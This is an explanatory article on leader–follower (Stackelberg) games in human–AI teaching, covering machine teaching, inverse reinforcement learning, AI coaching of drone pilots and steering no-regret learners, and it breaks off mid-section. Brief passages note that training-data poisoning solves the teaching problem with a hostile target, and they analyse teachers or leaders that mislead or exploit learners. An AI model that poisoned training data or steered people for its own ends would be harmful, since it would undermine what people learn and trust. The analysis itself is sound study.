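# Human–AI teaching as a leader–follower game, and learning a shared reward from interaction

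## The two players, the order of moves and the shared reward

When people and AI systems work or learn together, usually one side goes first and the other adapts. A teacher plans a lesson before the pupil tackles it, and a person who shares a kitchen with a robot works around the robot's routine. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, models such situations as Stackelberg games. One player, the leader, commits to a course of action first, anticipating how the other player, the follower, will respond. The follower sees what the leader has chosen before choosing its own action.

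The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg proposed the leader–follower game in 1934, according to *Mixed Leadership Stochastic Differential Game in Feedback Information Pattern with Applications* (2022). The standard example has two firms that choose how much to produce. A firm can profit considerably by committing to a quantity before its rival moves, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. Security agencies later adopted the model. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) describe software that schedules police patrols at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights, on the assumption that an attacker studies the patrols before choosing a target.

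With a human and an AI, the order of moves also matters because one is often learning from the other. A human who understands how an AI learns can pick lessons, demonstrations or rewards with the AI's reaction in mind. An AI can also act with the human's reaction in mind. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which a human walks towards a target while an AI unlocks doors. Only the human knows where the target is, so the AI can choose which doors to open partly to find out which way the human turns.

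### The two-agent Markov decision process

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Discounting has the same effect as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step.

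A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy, so the best action in s is the one with the highest Q-value.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of an agent walking along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy from the middle cell is to walk right, so that cell's value V satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The left-hand cell has a lower value, about 0.857, because it is further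 from the reward.

Kleine Büning and colleagues write the two-agent version, which adds a second set of actions, as (S, A₁, A₂, P, r, γ). In each state s the leader takes an action a from A₁ and the follower takes an action b from A₂, and P(s′ | s, a, b) is the chance that s′ comes next. The function r is the joint reward, which both players want to maximise, though possibly only one of them knows it. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two policies, write r and V as lists with one number per state, and let P also stand for the table of state-to-state probabilities that the two policies produce together. Each state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

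Once the leader has fixed π₁, the follower faces an ordinary one-agent problem, the induced environment. Its transition probabilities average over the leader's actions:

P₁(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

Suppose the corridor's floor is sound and steps fail because a leader controls the doors between cells and unlocks them with probability 0.8 at each step. The follower's numbers are then the same as above. If the leader always unlocks the doors, the value of the middle cell rises to 1 and that of the left-hand cell to 0.9. The leader's choice changes only how easily the follower can reach the reward, not the reward itself.

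### Commitment, best response and equilibrium

A commitment is a policy that the leader fixes, and the follower observes, before the follower chooses. Conitzer is strict about both halves of this: the leader cannot back out, and the follower must see what the leader has bound itself to. The follower's best response is the choice that maximises its own expected reward, given the commitment. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. Write u₁ for the leader's expected reward and BR(π₁) for the follower's set of best responses. The leader then solves

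max over π₁ of { max over π₂ in BR(π₁) of u₁(π₁, π₂) }.

When several responses are equally good for the follower, the inner maximum selects the one that is best for the leader. Game theorists call the resulting solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so a minimum replaces the inner maximum.

When both players know the joint reward and choose well, the leader commits to its half of the best joint plan, and the follower's best response secures the full value. Going first has a larger effect when the players' rewards differ, as a game with one state and one step can show. In this game, the leader picks the row U or D, the follower picks the column L or R, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

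| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the two players choose simultaneously, U is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader earns 2 instead of 1 if the follower plays L, and 4 instead of 3 if it plays R. The follower can work out that the leader will play U, so it plays L and the leader earns 2. Neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, so U and L form a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for simultaneous play.

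If the leader commits to D, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader earns 3. Merely stating an intention to play D would achieve nothing, because the leader would rather switch to U and collect 4 if the follower played R. The follower foresees the switch and plays L. Conitzer makes this point about the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs.

The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture that plays U with probability p. The follower then earns p from L and 1 − p from R, so it prefers R as long as p is below ½. When the follower plays R, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it wants the highest p at which the follower still plays R. At p = ½ the follower is indifferent. The leader earns 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing R, but only 1.5 if the follower plays L.

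The leader can earn almost 3.5 even if the follower doesn't break ties in the leader's favour. With p = 0.49, the follower strictly prefers R and the leader earns 3.49. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a theorem by the game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that in most games the leader can get as close as it likes to the payoff it would get with favourable tie-breaking. The convention of breaking ties in the leader's favour is there mainly so that a best commitment exists. Without it, the leader in this game could always do slightly better by moving p closer to one half.

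For mixing to help the leader, the follower must know the probabilities but not the outcome before it moves. Suppose the leader flips a fair coin between U and D and shows the follower the result. The follower plays L after U, which gives the leader 2, and R after D, which gives the leader 3. The leader averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by committing to D. Garrido-Merchán uses this same game and concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain from commitment. This is incorrect, because committing to D captures two thirds of the gain from 2 to 3.5.

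*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that, with the favourable tie-break, a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that this is because the leader could always commit to the strategy it would have played in that equilibrium. Commitment can, however, leave the follower worse off. In the game above, the follower earns 1 under simultaneous play and 1 when the leader commits to D, but 0.5 when the leader commits to the even mix.

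Korzhyk and colleagues also note that the leader must know the follower's payoffs to predict the follower's response, whereas the follower only has to see the leader's commitment. An AI that leads without knowing the joint reward therefore lacks the information it needs to lead well, but it can get that information from the human's responses.

### Three senses of leading

The literature uses "leading" for at least three arrangements, and a result about one need not hold for another.

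In the maze, the AI announces a policy for a whole episode (one complete run of the task). In effect, it picks a maze layout, which the human sees before starting. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, study this kind of commitment for players whose rewards differ. They prove that computing the best leader policy is NP-hard, even when the leader can't use memory or randomness. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

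The leader can instead move first within each step. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader takes an action a in the current state, and the follower sees a before taking b. The follower's policy, π₂(b | s, a), thus depends on the action itself. In the matrix game, this limits the leader to at most 3, because randomizing doesn't help when the follower sees the drawn action before responding. *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games* (2012) describes this kind of leader's advantage as "instantaneous not global". *Stackelberg stopping games* (2025) studies games in which the players decide when to stop, and finds that at the outset the leader may prefer to commit for the whole game.

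Leading can also mean adapting more slowly. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), both players learn by gradient steps, small adjustments in whichever direction improves their own objective. The ratio of the leader's step size to the follower's shrinks toward zero, so the follower has time to settle on a response before the leader has moved far. The leader's gradient also includes a term for how its own change will shift the follower's response. Without that term, a slow player would not be anticipating the follower's response. Neither player announces or commits to a policy, which makes this the loosest of the three arrangements and raises separate questions about play against learning algorithms.

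### Who takes which role

The mathematics allows either the human or the AI to lead. When the human leads, they fix a lesson, a demonstration or a reward, and the AI responds by learning. Garrido-Merchán describes curriculum design this way, with the teacher who selects tasks as the leader and the student who learns to solve them as the follower. When the AI leads, the human, who knows the reward, responds. Kleine Büning and colleagues contrast their maze with earlier work in which a human and a robot swap roles during training and the human steers what the robot learns. In the maze, the AI seeks out information itself and has no control over the human.

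Which player leads is sometimes largely the modeller's choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model against a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's judgements of the language model's answers. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer of the reward model as the leader and the training of the language model as the follower's response. STA-RLHF, a method described in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), instead makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. In the human–robot model of *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), both parties can take themselves to be the leader at once. Each then plans on the mistaken assumption that the other will yield.

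### A follower who makes mistakes

So far the follower has always found its best response. People do not, and the most common way to model their errors is the Boltzmann-rational rule, which economists and cognitive scientists use as well. Kleine Büning and colleagues write it as

π₂(b | s, π₁) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, b)).

Here Q*(s, b) is the Q-value of action b in the induced environment, assuming the follower plays optimally afterwards. The parameter β ≥ 0 measures the follower's reliability. At β = 0 the follower picks at random, and as β grows it approaches the best response. For β > 0, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones, because an action's probability falls exponentially as its Q-value drops.

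The rule changes the leader's best strategy in the matrix game. The follower now plays R with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))), and the leader earns 1 + p, plus 2 whenever the follower plays R. The even mix yields 2.5 instead of 3.5 at every finite β, because an indifferent follower splits its choices equally. At β = 5 the leader does best with p near 0.21, well below the even mix, and earns about 3.11. At β = 1 the follower is so erratic that influencing it gains the leader less than it gives up, so the leader's best commitment is U, which earns about 2.54. Even with a joint reward, the best a leader can achieve with a fallible follower is in general below the value of the best joint policy, as Kleine Büning and colleagues point out.

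The same rule also connects what a person does with what that person wants, which lets an AI that does not know the reward learn about it from the person's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes to be optimal or nearly so. In classical IRL, the observer watches an expert in one fixed environment. In interactive IRL, the observer is also the leader, so each policy it commits to changes the environment in which the human acts, and therefore what it can learn from the human's behaviour.

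## A teacher who anticipates how the learner updates

In a leader–follower game, the teacher leads by committing to a lesson, and the learner changes in response. A teacher who can predict that change can choose the lesson for its effect. Computer scientists call this problem machine teaching. It reverses the usual direction of machine learning, from data to model, by starting with the model the teacher wants the learner to have and looking for data that will produce it.

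### Choosing lessons for their effect

Let θ* be the target model, D a set of lessons, and θ̂(D) the model that the learner forms from D. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) writes the teacher's problem as

minimise over D: distance(θ̂(D), θ*) + τ × cost(D).

The cost term might be the number of examples, and τ sets how much weight the teacher gives it. The problem has two levels, with the learner's task inside the teacher's, because the teacher must work out what the learner would learn from a set of lessons in order to score it. As *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) points out, the teacher needs to know the learning algorithm even to write the problem down.

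When teaching is modelled as a Stackelberg game, the learner's update rule takes the place of the follower's best response. The rule is a best response if the learner picks the model with the lowest training error. The teacher's calculation is the same even if the learner follows a fixed habit and isn't maximising anything.

Suppose a learner must find the cut-off between short and long screws on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is 0.62. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the range each time, so it needs ten questions to get within a thousandth. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a screw of 0.6195 labelled "short" and one of 0.6205 labelled "long". Any cut-off consistent with both labels is within a thousandth of the true one. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) draws the same contrast between a learner that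 has to search for the cut-off and a teacher who can guide it there.

Both of those examples are true, and the teacher's advantage comes only from selecting them well. But the formula doesn't require the teacher to be honest or the target θ* to be good for the learner. An attacker who poisons a training set to make a system misbehave is solving the same problem with a different θ*.

Finding the best training set is usually hard. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), it remains an open problem in general and is especially difficult when no formula gives the learned model directly from the data.

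### A learner that moves halfway

When the teacher gives a sequence of lessons, choosing them is itself a Markov decision process. The state is the learner's current state, the actions are the lessons, the learner's update rule determines the transitions, and the reward increases as the learner gets closer to the target.

A simple example is a learner whose knowledge is a single number. It starts at 0, the target is 1, and each lesson moves it halfway to the number in the lesson. A teacher who states the truth gives the lessons 1 and 1, which bring the learner to 0.5 and then 0.75. A teacher who anticipates the halfway rule gives the lesson 2 first, which moves the learner to 1, and a second lesson of 1 keeps it there. If the learner instead moves all the way to each lesson, the first lesson takes it past the target to 2, when a lesson of 1 would have brought it to the target.

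| Lessons | Learner moves halfway | Learner moves all the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.75 | 1, then 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 2, then 1 |

When the teacher has the wrong model of the learner, its first lesson leaves the learner at 2, as far from the target as at the start. The truthful lesson would have brought the learner to the target. The error lasts one step here only because the second lesson happens to be 1.

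A teacher who watches the learner but still wrongly trusts the halfway rule does worse. When the learner is at 2, this teacher gives the lesson 0, expecting the learner to move halfway, to 1, but the learner goes all the way to 0. The teacher then gives the lesson 2, and the learner swings between 0 and 2 forever.

A teacher with a rough model of the learner can still do better than one who simply tells the truth, but only within limits. For example, if the teacher assumes the learner moves halfway toward each lesson when it actually moves a fraction k of the way, each lesson multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 2k, whereas a truthful lesson multiplies it by 1 − k. Ignoring the sign, the anticipating teacher leaves a smaller gap than the truthful one when k is below ⅔ and a larger gap when k is above it. The teacher must also be free to exaggerate, because if lessons can't go above 1, the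 best this teacher can do is tell the truth.

### A learner that chooses its own questions

Many systems that learn from people choose which questions to ask. A recommendation engine, for example, picks the film, and the user only says yes or no. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, worked out how a teacher should answer such a learner.

The learner solves a multi-armed bandit problem. It repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a 1 or a 0, aiming to collect as many 1s as possible. Each arm has a list of features x, and the learner's model assumes that the arm returns a 1 with probability σ(xᵀθ), where θ is an unknown list of weights and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. To pick an arm, the learner samples one θ from its current probability distribution over the weights and chooses the arm most likely to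 return a 1 under that θ, a method called Thompson sampling.

A naive teacher honestly answers 1 or 0 for each arm, while a planning teacher treats answering as a sequential decision problem. The state is the history of questions and answers so far, the action is the next answer, and the transitions are determined by how the learner updates and picks arms. The teacher knows the true weights θ* and earns xᵀθ* for each arm x that the learner goes on to try.

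A teacher who plans one step ahead considers which arm each answer would lead the learner to try next. The current arm's reward doesn't affect this choice, since the learner has already picked that arm. In one example with ten arms, the learner begins with arm 6, which gives a reward only 6% of the time, so an honest answer is almost certainly 0. The planning teacher answers 1 because that makes the learner more likely to try arms near the best one. People do something similar when they "like" a mediocre song to get more of its genre.

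A learner that takes such an answer at face value comes to believe something false about arm 6. Peltola and colleagues therefore also built a learner that models its teacher. It assumes that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, with reliability β, and chooses answers according to their value in the teacher's own planning problem. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the θ that would make those answers sensible. With two unrelated arms and a teacher who never errs, one answer shows which arm is better, because the teacher answers 1 for the better arm and 0 for the other. A learner that ignores the teacher's purpose must try both arms several times.

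The simulations used a word-search task. In each of 100 runs, the learner had 100 random words as arms, one of which was the teacher's target, and asked 30 questions. Results improved markedly when the teacher planned, even if the learner took every answer literally, and improved markedly again when the learner modelled the planning teacher. Looking three or four steps ahead instead of one helped further.

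The gains depended on how well the teacher and learner matched. A learner that expected a planning teacher but got a naive one did much worse than a literal learner with the same teacher. A mixture model, in which the learner also estimates how much its teacher is planning, performed nearly as well as the correct model with either teacher. The planning teacher helped a literal learner less when more of the words were relevant to the target, because honest answers were then already more informative.

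Ten university students and researchers then acted as the teacher. For each of 20 target words, they answered 15 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this word relevant to the target?" They worked with two versions of the learner, one that took answers literally and one that used the mixture model, without knowing which they had. They earned more reward with the mixture learner, and the difference was significant at the 0.01 level after 12 questions.

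The experiment compared two learners, so it supports the claim that a system does better when it allows for strategic answers. It is weaker evidence that people plan as the model assumes, because the mixture could have done better by fitting other departures from literal answering. The task was also small, with only 20 candidate words.

### Learning from the examples that the teacher passed over

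The bandit teacher can give only two answers. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to learners that adjust many continuous parameters by gradient steps.

In each round their teacher receives a random batch of examples, 20 in the experiments, and picks one. If the learner's parameters are w, the target is w*, and an example would move the learner by −ηg, where η is the step size and g the gradient, then the squared distance to the target falls by

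2η⟨w − w*, g⟩ − η²‖g‖².

The term in angle brackets measures how far the step points towards the target, and the last term penalises steps large enough to overshoot. The teacher picks the example with the largest total. When it can't see the learner's parameters, it estimates the total from the predictions the learner reports each round.

An ordinary learner takes the step −ηg. The teacher-aware learner adds −2βη²(g − ḡ), where ḡ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by how likely the teacher was to pick each example. This pushes the learner further in the direction that sets the chosen example apart from the others. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher picks one exercise out of twenty can infer that it probably deals with something the pupil has wrong.

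Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress per step as the ordinary one, but not that it learns faster. The example the teacher chooses must also look the most useful by the learner's own estimate, its advantage over the runner-up must point towards the target, and β must be large enough.

On tasks that included regression, image classification and learning a reward map, the teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, while the ordinary learner with the same teacher was usually only partway to convergence by then. The teacher-aware learner had an advantage even when it saw only one rejected example beside the chosen one.

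Larger steps may explain part of this. The learning rate was 0.001 throughout and β was around 10,000, so the coefficient on the second adjustment was about 0.02, twenty times the coefficient on the ordinary step. A naive learner with a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

A test with human teachers suggests that step size doesn't fully explain the teacher-aware learner's advantage. Participants saw a five-by-five map of good, bad and neutral tiles and, in each round, picked the most helpful of ten arrows to show the learner. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner ended significantly closer to the true rewards than an ordinary learner with the same human teacher. But when a program picked the arrows at random, teacher awareness didn't help, because the learner's update rule treated random choices as intentional. Machine teachers, whose choices fitted the learner's assumptions,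 also got better results than people did.

### Changing how the learner learns

The lesson 2 gets the halfway learner to the target sooner but doesn't make it learn any faster on its own. With a new target and no teacher, it would again need many lessons. *Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) addresses this problem for learners whose inductive biases can change. These biases make a learner prefer some models to others before it sees the data.

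In the paper's example, a person builds a statistical model with the help of an AI assistant. The person doesn't know about collinearity, where several variables carry nearly the same information and a model needs only one of them. An assistant that optimizes only the current model can leave out the duplicates. The model comes out well, but the person still doesn't know about collinearity and will build a worse one the next time they work from the full data.

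Çelikok and colleagues call this manipulation and measure it as the distance between the learner's final model and the model it would have formed alone from all the data. They prove that a teacher who never changes unsuitable biases must either manipulate the learner or settle for a model that could have been better. A teacher who can change the biases can avoid both outcomes.

By this definition, though, a teacher who shows a beginner a few well-chosen true examples is also manipulating them, if the beginner would have reached the wrong conclusion alone with the full data. The definition depends only on outcomes, and many people would use the word "manipulation" only for something worse.

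Whether the teacher tries to change the learner's biases depends on how much weight it gives to future datasets. In the simulations, the assistant could suggest a variable or, at a higher cost, explain collinearity. Never explaining was the best policy if only the current dataset counted, but a teacher who explained had the lowest total cost when current and future datasets counted equally. On ten new datasets without a teacher, the errors of simulated learners who understood collinearity had an average cost of 2.18, against 12.34 for those who did not.

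The size of that difference is weak evidence about people, because the simulation assumed that each explanation works half the time and that a learner who understands collinearity will avoid duplicates. But the experiment does show that a teacher optimising for the task at hand has no reason to leave the learner more capable, even when it could. A teacher using the same method also chose practice tasks for a neural network, which reached a good starting point for new tasks faster than it did with randomly selected ones.

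### When the teacher doesn't know the rule

Every teacher discussed so far has a model of how its learner updates. Someone teaching an AI system rarely has such a model, and an AI teaching a person has even less information about how its learner updates.

One answer is to choose lessons that work tolerably for a range of learners. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* mentions planning for either the worst learner or the average one. Suppose the teacher of the number-learner thinks it equally likely that the learner moves halfway or all the way to the lesson. To minimise the expected squared error after one lesson, the teacher should give the lesson 1.2. The learner then lands on 0.6 or 1.2, missing the target either way.

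But the teacher can also see where the learner landed, so one imperfect lesson is enough to tell which rule the learner follows, even without a learner model. If the learner landed at 0.6, it moves halfway toward each lesson, and a lesson of 1.4 will take it exactly to 1. If it landed at 1.2, it moves all the way, and a lesson of 1 will take it there.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, turn this into a general method. The robot keeps a probability for each rule the person might learn by. It predicts what the person would believe after the next lesson under each rule, gives the lesson, and shifts probability towards the rules whose predictions were accurate.

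In Losey and O'Malley's teaching example, a robot arm moves towards a plate, and its motion should show the person that the goal is the plate and not a nearby cup. Some simulated people learn best from exaggerated motions and others from direct ones. A robot that never updated its initial guess about how the person learns kept compromising between the two. After about five rounds, a robot that inferred each person's learning rule taught as well as one that knew the rule from the start, even when its initial guess was wrong. Losey and O'Malley also propose that the robot should sometimes choose a lesson because different kinds of learners would react to it differently.

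The method also works when the person is the teacher. A person who points to a short screw might be choosing any short screw or deliberately choosing the longest one that still counts as short, and the robot can learn far more about the cut-off from the deliberate choice. Robots that inferred each person's teaching style made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone taught the same way. In a harder test, robots inferred rewards from simulated demonstrations on an eight-by-eight grid, where teaching styles varied continuously. Inferring the style again led to better behaviour in every condition than assuming either of the two extremes.

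This only partly answers the objection. In the teaching example, the robot has a list of two possible learning rules, one of which is correct. It also sees the person's beliefs exactly after every lesson, and the person's way of learning never changes. Losey and O'Malley suggest that modeling how the rule changes over time could relax the last assumption. All the users were simulated, so the results show that a teacher can identify a learner's rule from a short list, but not whether anyone can write a list that includes the right rule for real people.

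### An AI that coaches people

A study of drone racing puts an AI in the teacher's place with real learners. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach that shares the controls with a beginner. The drone executes

λ × (expert's command) + (1 − λ) × (learner's command),

and the coach sets λ, the amount of help, from moment to moment. At λ = 0 the learner flies alone, and at λ = 1 the expert program has full control.

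The coach and the learner have different rewards. The learner wants to fly well now, with whatever help is available. The coach's objective is how well the learner would fly if the help stopped, which Wang and colleagues call the value of independence. If the coach had the learner's objective, its best strategy would be to keep helping.

The coach needs a model of the learner to anticipate the effect of its help. In this model, the learner has a skill level between 0 and 1 and makes Boltzmann-rational errors that shrink as skill rises. Skill may rise or fall after a success, and it may rise after a failure. Beginners gain most from successes, and skilled learners gain more from failures.

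Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a beginner improves after 30% of successes and 10% of failures. Help that raises the success rate from 40% to 80% then raises the chance of improving on each attempt from 18% to 26%. For a skilled learner who improves after 10% of successes and 30% of failures, the same help lowers that chance from 22% to 14%, so the coach should help less.

Wang and colleagues built these patterns into the model without measuring them in the participants. In case the assumed values were wrong, they varied them at random during training so that the coach would train with many kinds of simulated learner. With real people, the coach estimates skill separately for each gate on the course from how fast the learner gets through it. It also schedules regular laps without help so that its assistance doesn't distort the estimates.

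The experiment had 33 participants in three groups of 11, nearly all with little or no drone-flying experience. They flew in a simulator and controlled only the steering. One group had the new coach, another had a coach that gradually reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the third had a copilot that stepped in as little as possible to keep the flight safe and on course. Everyone flew two laps alone, then 15 laps of training over about 40 minutes, then two more laps alone.

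| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed fading | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal copilot | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The new coach's group improved significantly on both measures and had the largest average gains. But direct comparisons between the groups gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so they don't support Wang and colleagues' description of the result as a significant gain over the other coaches. A significant improvement in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two groups differ significantly.

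The estimated differences are fairly large, and with 11 people per group the study could easily have missed a real effect, so the result is promising but needs a bigger trial. That trial should also include a later test of whether the skill lasts and a group that practises without a coach, since some of the improvement presumably came from the 40 minutes of flying itself.

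## Who leads when both sides keep adapting

In the drone study, the coach adjusted its help to the learner while the learner adjusted to the help, and neither announced a policy in advance. Many interactions between people and AI systems work this way. One side can still lead by behaving steadily, because the other side adapts to what it has seen and will come to treat that behaviour much like an announced commitment.

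### Steady play as a commitment

Suppose two players repeat the U/D game from the first section many times, choosing simultaneously in every round. In a single round, the row player earns 2. If it could commit to playing U slightly less than half the time, it would earn almost 3.5. Neither player can commit here, but the column player uses a learning algorithm to choose between L and R.

Designers of such algorithms often require them to be "no-regret". After T rounds, the learner's regret is the total it would have earned by repeating its best single action, minus the total it did earn:

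Regret(T) = max over b of Σₜ u₂(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u₂(aₜ, bₜ).

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions in round t, and u₂ is the learner's payoff. Whatever the other player does, the expected regret of a no-regret algorithm grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η × the total that action would have earned so far). η sets how quickly the learner reacts.

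Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player who knows both sides' payoffs can earn nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. If V is the leader's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium, then for any ε > 0 the player can earn at least (V − ε)T over T rounds, minus an amount that grows more slowly than T. The theorem assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of the learner's other actions always matches or beats.

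The proof only requires the row player to use the same strategy in every round. If the row player always plays U with probability 0.49, the learner can expect 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so it loses an expected 0.02 each time it plays L. A learner whose expected regret is at most 1,000 can therefore play L in at most 50,000 rounds on average, which is 5% of a million-round game. The row player earns 3.49 when the learner plays R and 1.49 when it plays L, so it averages at least 3.39 per round.

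A wider margin gives the learner a stronger reason to play R. If the row player plays U with probability 0.45, L earns the learner 0.1 less per round than R on average, so the learner can play L in at most 1% of the rounds, and the row player averages at least 3.43. In a longer game, the row player can move the probability of U closer to one half.

To lead in this way, the row player has to accept regret of its own. Its payoff from U is 1 higher than from D whatever the learner does, so each play of D adds 1 to its regret. It can lead only because it doesn't adapt. If it also ran a no-regret algorithm, it would almost entirely stop playing D, the learner would settle on L, and the row player's payoff would return to 2.

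Once the learner has settled on R, the row player can switch to U and collect 4. If it plays D for the first half of the game and U for the second, R builds up a lead over L that takes the whole second half to erase, so a learner using multiplicative weights keeps playing R until nearly the end. The row player earns 3 and then 4, averaging 3.5 again. Deng and colleagues prove that when the learner has only two actions, no strategy can beat V by more than a vanishing amount per round.

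With three actions, the same kind of switch can be beneficial. In the following game, adapted from their proof, each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a tiny positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the leader can do better against a learner that nearly always plays the action with the best record so far. Suppose the leader plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner plays Left at first, and the leader earns 0. After the switch, Left's record soon falls below zero. Middle is now the best response, but its losses from the first half take the rest of the game to make up. The learner therefore plays Right, and the leader earns 2 per round for nearly all of the second half, which brings the leader's average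 over the whole game close to 1.

A learner can protect itself by meeting a stricter standard, no swap regret. This means it could not have gained much by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. The learner in the example fails this standard because it would have earned 1 more per round by playing Middle wherever it played Right in the second half. Deng and colleagues show that a leader facing a learner with no swap regret can't average more than V in the long run. They also cite a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

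These results are about a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a leader facing two no-regret learners earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. An AI facing several people who adapt to it and to each other therefore can't count on earning that value.

### When the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs

The row player could choose 0.49 only because it knew that the learner switches from R to L at one half. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove that no method lets a leader that knows only its own payoffs find such a point through play against every no-regret learner.

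The proof uses two games in which the leader has the same payoffs and the learner has different ones. For any strategy the leader adopts, there is a no-regret algorithm for the learner that lets the leader approach its Stackelberg value in one game but leaves it short of its Stackelberg value in the other by a fixed amount per round, on average. This holds even if the leader knows that it is in one of these two games. If it knew which one, it could steer the learner, so the obstacle is finding out the learner's payoffs. A no-regret guarantee limits the learner's total loss but doesn't determine what it does in any particular round, so the learner has some room to respond in ways that hide its payoffs.

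The leader only needs to know which of its own mixtures make each action the learner's best response, not the exact payoffs. In the U/D game, this means knowing the probability of U at which the learner is indifferent. Doubling all the learner's payoffs wouldn't change this probability, and neither would adding 5 to both of its payoffs in row U. Zhang and colleagues show that if a leader can estimate these regions of mixtures accurately in a vanishing fraction of the rounds, it can play a mixture safely inside the best region for the rest of the game, and its average payoff will approach V.

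They describe two kinds of learner for which this is possible. The first has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have done better against the leader's last move. The leader can play a mixture, see which way the learner shifts, and halve the range that must contain the point where the learner's preferred action changes. Whether a similar search works for learners with more than two actions is an open question.

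The second kind of learner updates by a rule the leader knows, such as multiplicative weights. In the U/D game, the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability of R to its probability of L rises by η each time the leader plays D and falls by η each time the leader plays U. A leader who knows η can infer the differences in the learner's payoffs from these changes. The learner may add random noise to its updates to hide these differences, but the leader can average out the noise by repeating the test.

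Even where learning is possible, it may be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that any method that finds the best commitment by asking for best responses can be converted into one that works through repeated play. If the original method asks for Q best responses, the converted one may take a number of rounds exponential in Q. The paper says this works against a generic no-regret learner, which seems to conflict with the impossibility result. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a result about learners with no adaptive regret, which roughly means low regret over every stretch of the game. The two results are compatible on that narrower reading.

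Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods also assume that the leader sees the learner's exact probabilities in each round. An AI playing with a person can observe only the person's choices, not the probabilities behind them or the rule that updates them. Experiments therefore have to test whether an AI can steer people at all, and those done so far have used simpler games in which each side adjusts a quantity.

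### How speed selects the outcome

Suppose a person chooses a number h, a machine chooses a number m, and each wants a low cost:

human's cost = ½(h − 1)² + ½m²

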